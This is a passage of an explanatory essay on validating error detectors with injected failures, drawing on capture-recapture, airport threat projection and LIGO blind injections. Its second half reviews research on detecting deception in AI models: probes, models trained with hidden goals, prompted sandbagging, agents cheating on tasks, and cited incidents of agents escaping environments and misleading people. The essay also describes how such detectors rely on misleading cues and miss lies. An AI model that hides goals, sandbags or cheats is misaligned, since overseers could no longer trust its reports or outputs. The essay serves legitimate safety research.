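The estimate requires the detectors to be independent, meaning that A is equally likely to catch a failure whether or not B caught it. Detectors usually aren't independent, because some failures are easier for both to catch. In the next example, each detector catches 80% of clear failures and 20% of faint ones, and the two are independent within each group.

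| Failures | True number | A finds | B finds | Both find | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Faint | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| All together | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 74 |

Testers who ignored the difference would estimate 74 failures instead of 100, and put each detector's recall at 68% instead of 50%. Making a separate estimate for each group corrects this error in this example, but testers have to know which differences matter. The estimates also leave out failures that neither detector could ever find.

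Dependence can also bias the estimate upwards. The Air Force report notes that if two people search in different ways, their lists will overlap too little and the estimated total will be too high. This could happen if one detector examined only the sound of the alarm and the other only the patient's trace.

You can't tell from the counts how dependent two detectors are. In the first example, A alone found 20 failures, B alone found 10, and both found 40. If the detectors are independent, 5 more failures escaped both, but 20 or 50 more would fit those counts equally well. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) explains that this problem affects every form of capture-recapture, because models that fit the observed data identically can give arbitrarily different totals. It advises against estimating the total at all if no suitable assumption can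 be found.

Software inspectors have had this problem too. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute underestimates to violations of the models' assumptions and propose using past experience to correct them. Two language models trained on similar data may miss even more of the same errors than two inspectors would.

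Random review avoids most of this difficulty. If people read a random sample of all records, the detector's output does not affect which failures they see, so the share of those failures it flagged is a fair estimate of its recall. The estimate will be too high only if the reviewers tend to miss the same failures as the detector.

### Threats projected onto luggage

Testers can also inject errors while a system is in use, without warning the people who review its output. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The security officers who screen bags know that these tests occur, but not on which bags. An officer who reports a projected threat immediately learns that it was a test, then checks the bag again without the added image.

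Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared nearly 1.2 million projected threats at a European airport with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who caught more projected threats also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item.

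However, screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of projected threats. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who detects 90% of projected threats to detect 90% of real ones. The projected-threat score is therefore useful for comparing screeners but overstates how many real threats they find. Even the 79% may not apply to real attackers, because the airport's own staff chose the items and where to hide them.

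Some projected threats are easy to recognise as tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through another object, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons.

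Live injection also affects the people it tests. They are more likely to miss something they rarely see, so regular test threats may keep them alert. This airport projected threats onto 2.9% of bags, and detection might fall if it stopped. But screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no test image.

### Blind injections at gravitational-wave observatories

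Physicists have used blind injections to test the search for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as the merger of two black holes. LIGO, a pair of observatories in the United States, measures how these waves change the distances between mirrors. Its scientists can add a simulated signal to recorded data (a software injection) or move a mirror to produce the signal in the instrument (a hardware injection).

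Researchers can easily run many software injections and use a few hardware injections to check whether the software ones are realistic. *Testing the LIGO Inspiral Analysis with Hardware Injections* compared the two and found software injections adequate for measuring how well the search detected signals from pairs of stars or black holes spiralling together. In *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that a hardware injection, which moves a mirror, doesn't exactly reproduce the effect of a real wave, but the difference is well understood and matters only at high frequencies. Testers of AI systems have no comparable theory of what a natural failure should look like, so live injections can't replace natural failures in the same way.

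In a blind injection, a few people secretly add signals, or add none, and reveal what they did only after the analysis. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes the first such test, which used data from 2007. One of three search programs flagged the injected signal, another scored it too low to flag, and the third didn't search that range of frequencies. The scientists calculated a chance of about 10% that noise would produce such an event somewhere in their searches, and they neither confirmed the signal nor ruled it out. A test of the first program alone would have counted this as a success, even though the organisation did not announce a detection.

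A second test, in September 2010, went further. LIGO recounts that scientists alerted telescopes, spent months analysing the signal, and wrote and approved a paper announcing the discovery. They then opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal was an injection. It was meant to look like the merger of a neutron star and a black hole, but it looked like two black holes in the wrong part of the sky because the injection team had used old software with an outdated signal model and a sign error. Even a carefully planned injection can differ from what its makers intended.

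Blind injections take a lot of time. In *LIGO-Virgo “firedrills”*, Katsavounidis (2021) also warns that analysts may pay less attention to a signal if they suspect it is a test, and suggests limiting such tests to a short period announced in advance. By 2016, Biwer and colleagues reported that LIGO had no plans for further blind injections.

The hospital could run a similar test by connecting a spare monitor to a patient simulator, which produces an artificial heartbeat. Engineers would block the monitor's alarm, tell only a few people, and see whether the recording reached the archive, the detector flagged it and a reviewer acted on the flag. They should never do this with a monitor that a patient depends on. Such tests could reveal a broken step that an edited archive could not, but there would be too few of them to measure recall, and the errors would still be injected.

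### A validation procedure

1. Fix the detector, its threshold and the injected test set before examining any natural failures. Write down the recall that the injected errors predict for each kind of failure.

2. Choose ordinary records from the period and setting in which people will use the detector. Run the detector on them, then review the flagged records or a random sample of them.

3. Review a random sample of the unflagged records. Mix them with the flagged ones and hide the detector's verdicts, so that reviewers apply the same standard to both. Have a second person review some of them independently.

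4. Search complaints and incident logs, and provoke failures if there are still too few. Label each failure with its source and keep these groups out of the estimate of recall in use.

5. Sort the natural failures by kind and severity. If a kind has no matching injection operator, add one or state that the test doesn't cover it.

6. Compare recall on natural failures with the recall predicted in step 1, after reweighting the prediction to the natural mix. Give an interval for each figure, and leave out any failures that testers know about only because the detector flagged them, unless random review supplies the matching estimate of its misses.

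7. If the figures disagree, check the labels first, then use sham edits and surface baselines to look for edit traces. If neither explains the gap, the injected errors are probably too easy or too hard.

8. Revise the injected set if necessary, and test the new version on natural failures that played no part in the revision.

9. Run a few live injections to check the steps between the system's error and a person's response. Repeat the random review whenever the system, the detector or the records change substantially.

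### What a benchmark report should disclose

| Premise | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1. Edits create failures and untouched records are sound | The number of edits made, discarded and checked for each operator, with the rate of bad labels found; how many good records people checked and how many errors they found |
| 2. The detector reacts to the error | Flag rates on clean parents and sham edits; the best surface baseline's score; whether the detector trained on the same operators or generator |
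| 3. Kinds match | Where the list of error kinds came from, and which known natural kinds are missing |
| 3. Proportions match | Recall and number of records for each operator and strength; the source of any weights used to combine them |
| 3. Difficulty matches | Recall on natural failures at the same threshold, with their number, the interval and how testers found them; if there were none, a statement that nobody has tested this |
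| 4. Good records resemble those in use | How testers selected the good records, and the false-alarm rate on a random sample of ordinary ones |
| 5. Figures allow for prevalence | Prevalence in the test and in use, with its uncertainty; how testers chose the threshold; the expected precision and number of flags in use |

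## When no natural failure has been observed: detectors of deception in AI models

Validating a set of injected errors requires at least a few natural failures whose labels people accept, and developers of deception detectors have hardly any. Their detectors are meant to flag an AI model that misleads people for reasons of its own, for example by hiding a goal or deliberately doing badly on a test. Many of these detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Others are language models that read the transcript.

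Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet test such a detector properly. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Their argument has four steps:

1. To evaluate a detector, testers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.
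2. The deceptive examples must be strategic, because a detector that catches simpler deception may miss the strategic kind.
3. To label an example as strategic, testers must know what the model believes and wants.
4. Nobody can yet establish this reliably for current models.

If all four are true, a detector of strategic deception might already exist, but nobody could show that it works.

### Replies to the argument

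How good testers' labels need to be depends on what the detector is for. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, distinguish two uses. If a detector only adds to other evidence of misbehaviour, testers can label runs by what the model did, whatever it believed. If the detector has to support a claim such as "there is a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a hidden goal", testers need to know what the model believes.

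The argument for requiring strategic examples depends on the difference between instinctive and deliberate deception. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to mislead an opponent. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. One reply is that both kinds of deception may leave the same signs in a model's activations. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that nobody can check it without strategic examples.

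Another reply is to build a detector for statements that the model believes are false, whatever its motive. Such statements are much easier to produce, and testers no longer have to know what the model wants. But they still have to know what it believes, and the detector would miss deception that uses only true statements.

A model's beliefs are hard to establish because it may not take a prompt at face value. One benchmark casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and has a reason to hide a breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing fiction, so it may not have been trying to deceive anyone. In another test, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and found that Gemini was very hard to persuade to say otherwise. The prompt may have changed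 what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

Testers can sometimes read a model's intentions in its written reasoning. But if they rely on this, they will label as honest any deception that the model does not write down. They can also train a belief into a model, but then they have to use the same uncertain methods to check that the training worked. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about AI agents carrying out tasks, because an agent's actions can contradict its words.

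*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent incidents in which agents escaped from closed environments, hacked companies and tried to mislead people. These incidents make it harder to argue that natural examples do not exist. Testers would still have to show that each agent was deceiving people deliberately, and would need enough cases to measure a detector's recall.

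### Three substitutes

In the meantime, researchers use three kinds of artificial case.

| Substitute | Source of the label | Premises left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted lies | The model contradicts what it says when asked neutrally | 1, if the model is playing a part or believes the prompt; 2, if the detector responds to the instruction to lie; 3 |
| Scripted dialogues | A researcher writes a false answer into the transcript | 3, because the model did not choose to give the answer |
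| Models trained to have a hidden flaw | The model denies a goal that training gave it | 1, if the model does not believe it has the goal; 3, because natural deception may arise differently |

Scripted dialogues contain injected errors, while the other two methods produce semi-natural ones. None of the three methods tests premise 3, because there is no accepted set of natural cases to compare the errors with. They also don't show how common deception is in actual use, which testers need to know to estimate precision.

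### Scripted answers and a model's own answers

Researchers call scripted answers "off-policy" and a model's own answers "on-policy". Scripted answers are convenient because researchers can use one set of transcripts with many models. FIBS, the collection that Hollinsworth and colleagues built to train probes, has 163,016 transcripts. In about three quarters of them, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the scripted reply is "Yes" or "No". The first answer and the reply may each be honest or false, so a probe can't detect a false reply from the word "Yes" or "No" alone.

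The team then tested the probes on answers that models had produced themselves. It chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten neutral runs, then added a misleading hint. The model kept its original answer in some runs and switched in others. For Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the team's most flexible probe distinguished kept answers from switched ones almost perfectly, so its training on scripted answers had transferred to the models' own answers. But it worked about as well to ask the model whether it would have given the same answer without help and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

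Training on a model's own lies does not guarantee better transfer to other types of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. They trained Gemma 3 models on half the types of lie to say whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than before training.

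How well a detector transferred to new lies depended on how similar they looked to the lies it was trained on. Detectors trained on one kind of case where a model falsely claimed to lack an ability could also spot deliberately bad chess, but those trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. The labels were also uncertain. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them on review, and Hopkins and colleagues say they find even the revised labels hard to trust.

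Instructions to lie can also affect what a probe learns. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to tell with lies it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. A probe trained on the instructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on the uninstructed ones, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on uninstructed lies. A probe trained on uninstructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on the instructed ones.

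The drop from 0.93 to 0.89 is small, but when a classifier trained on instructed lies also had to name the type of deception, it correctly identified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions. The uninstructed lies are not fully natural, because GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios to provoke them.

### Models trained to hide something

"Model organisms" are models that researchers have trained to have a known flaw. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the facts they were supposed to be lying about, so they trained 13 new ones that reason in writing. One acts on a belief that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. To verify the beliefs, the team kept only runs in which the model's written reasoning showed clear signs of them.

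The researchers also checked whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French can require choosing a masculine or feminine ending. On such tasks, the gender models behaved as intended 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with a newer one.

They then compared detectors on prompted lies and on these trained lies. The table gives medians, and 0.5 is chance for both measures.

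| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse on trained lies. Part of the drop comes from the threshold, which the team set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The answer probe's balanced accuracy was almost at chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, so its scores still partly separated lies from honest answers.

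To test whether training had caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make ordinary models keep the same secret about gender. The answer probe and the unrelated questions did poorly on the prompted models too, so training can't be the whole explanation. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on them, which suggests that training made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

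A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82. This detector had an advantage, because the team had built its models so that their beliefs appeared in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues recognise that the problem is circular. To show that a model is lying, testers must detect the lie in some other way, so their test can include only lies that someone already knows how to detect.

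Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better with probes trained on FIBS. They tested the probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' hidden behaviours and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately does badly at maths. Asking the model directly again did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probes.

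The team's own model promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers but behaves normally with free users. It tells both groups that it has no such goal. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model does not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user, so its denial is not a lie.

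They offer a similar explanation for the maths model. The AUROC for that model rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, and another tool for interpreting activations supported their account. They may well be right, but disputed labels make a detector hard to test. A low score may mean that the detector is poor or that the label is wrong, and if researchers use the detector's own output to decide which, the detector can hardly fail the test.

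### Cases that nobody planted

Models from Chinese developers allow a more natural test, because they sometimes repeat false official positions on politically sensitive subjects. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked six models 90 questions on these subjects and collected at least 100 false and 100 truthful answers from each model. Their probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

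This is the best evidence so far that training on artificial falsehoods can transfer to falsehoods that no experimenter asked for. But the test was easier than ordinary use, because the team kept only answers that a judge model rated as clearly truthful or clearly false. The judge's ratings were based on the content of the answers, so they don't show whether the model believed otherwise. Even if the model did, repeating an official position may be a trained reflex, which Smith and colleagues would not count as strategic.

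Natural misbehaviour by AI agents is easier to label when it shows in their actions. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks. The dataset includes 103 natural runs in which the agent cheated by getting round the task's rules, and 32 in which it gave up early. METR also looked for natural sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) but found no severe examples. It therefore prompted models to sandbag or misbehave in related ways, which produced 1,505 runs.

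In the prompted runs, the models often mentioned their instructions, which made those runs easy to identify. METR had another model reword these passages, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". It put the reasoning from every run, including the harmless ones, through the same process so that signs of editing would not reveal which runs it had prompted. This works like a sham edit. However, the rewording can't change the fact that the models sabotaged the tasks because METR had asked them to.

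On runs that people had reviewed, the best detector caught 87% of cheating and 78% of sandbagging at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The difference does not measure transfer, because cheating and sandbagging are different behaviours. The detector may also catch less than 87% of natural cheating in general, because METR found its examples partly through keyword searches and unusual scores, which favour conspicuous cases. METR's detectors have also missed a few obvious cases in other evaluations.

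METR warns that the prompted runs are often obvious and that some sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a transcript. It concludes that a good score on MALT is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

### What agreement among artificial tests is worth

Some researchers see transfer between varied artificial cases as useful evidence. If a detector trained on one kind of lie also catches lies in other settings and languages, it may have found something common to lying. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained only on English lies that perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Probes also transferred between role-play and a bluffing game. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for specialised detectors, but its results also suggest transfer. A probe trained for a particular type of deception was among the three best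 at detecting that type in only 8 of 16 cases, and many probes did well on the same types.

Artificial cases of deception may share something that natural deception lacks. Every lie in *Rift* was told on request, so the probe could be responding to the request. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found such a cue in a text-based sandbagging detector. Its recall was 89% when the deceptive and honest answers came from a mixture of models, but 2% when they came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, and could even tell one model's honest answers from another's.

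The strongest support for the objection comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most earlier probes could separate the true answers from the false ones, but the prompt alone was enough to tell them apart. To remove this cue, the team placed both answers after the flat-earther's prompt.

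Another test made the correct answer break an instruction. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the detector receives either "(13)" or "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
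| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: facts, some with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC far below 0.5 means the probe usually rated the false answer as more truthful. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance on the arithmetic test, and that one did worse than chance with separate prompts. In ordinary training data, honest answers usually follow instructions, so a probe can learn to detect obedience instead of truth.

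Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes. Under this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it claims the earth is flat, even if it has taken on the character's beliefs. One could argue that such a claim is not a lie, but this objection does not affect the arithmetic test, which has no character.

Passing a test is weak evidence that a detector tracks deception if a detector that uses the wrong cue would probably pass too. Suppose a true deception detector has a 95% chance of passing each artificial test, and one that relies on obedience has a 90% chance. If the results are independent, passing ten tests multiplies the odds that the detector is the first kind rather than the second by only (0.95 ÷ 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7. If the second detector has only a 5% chance of passing a different test, because obedience points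 to the wrong answer there, a single pass multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19.

Varied artificial cases are therefore useful if they break the cues a detector might rely on. Adding languages or topics does little if the model lies on request in every case. The new probe's score of 0.976 shows that training on cases that break these cues can help. Its perfect score on the arithmetic test is less impressive because its training data contained conflicts similar to those in the test.

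But developers can test only the cues they have thought of. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the team's tests for misleading cues, yet its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. It must have been relying on something nobody had identified.
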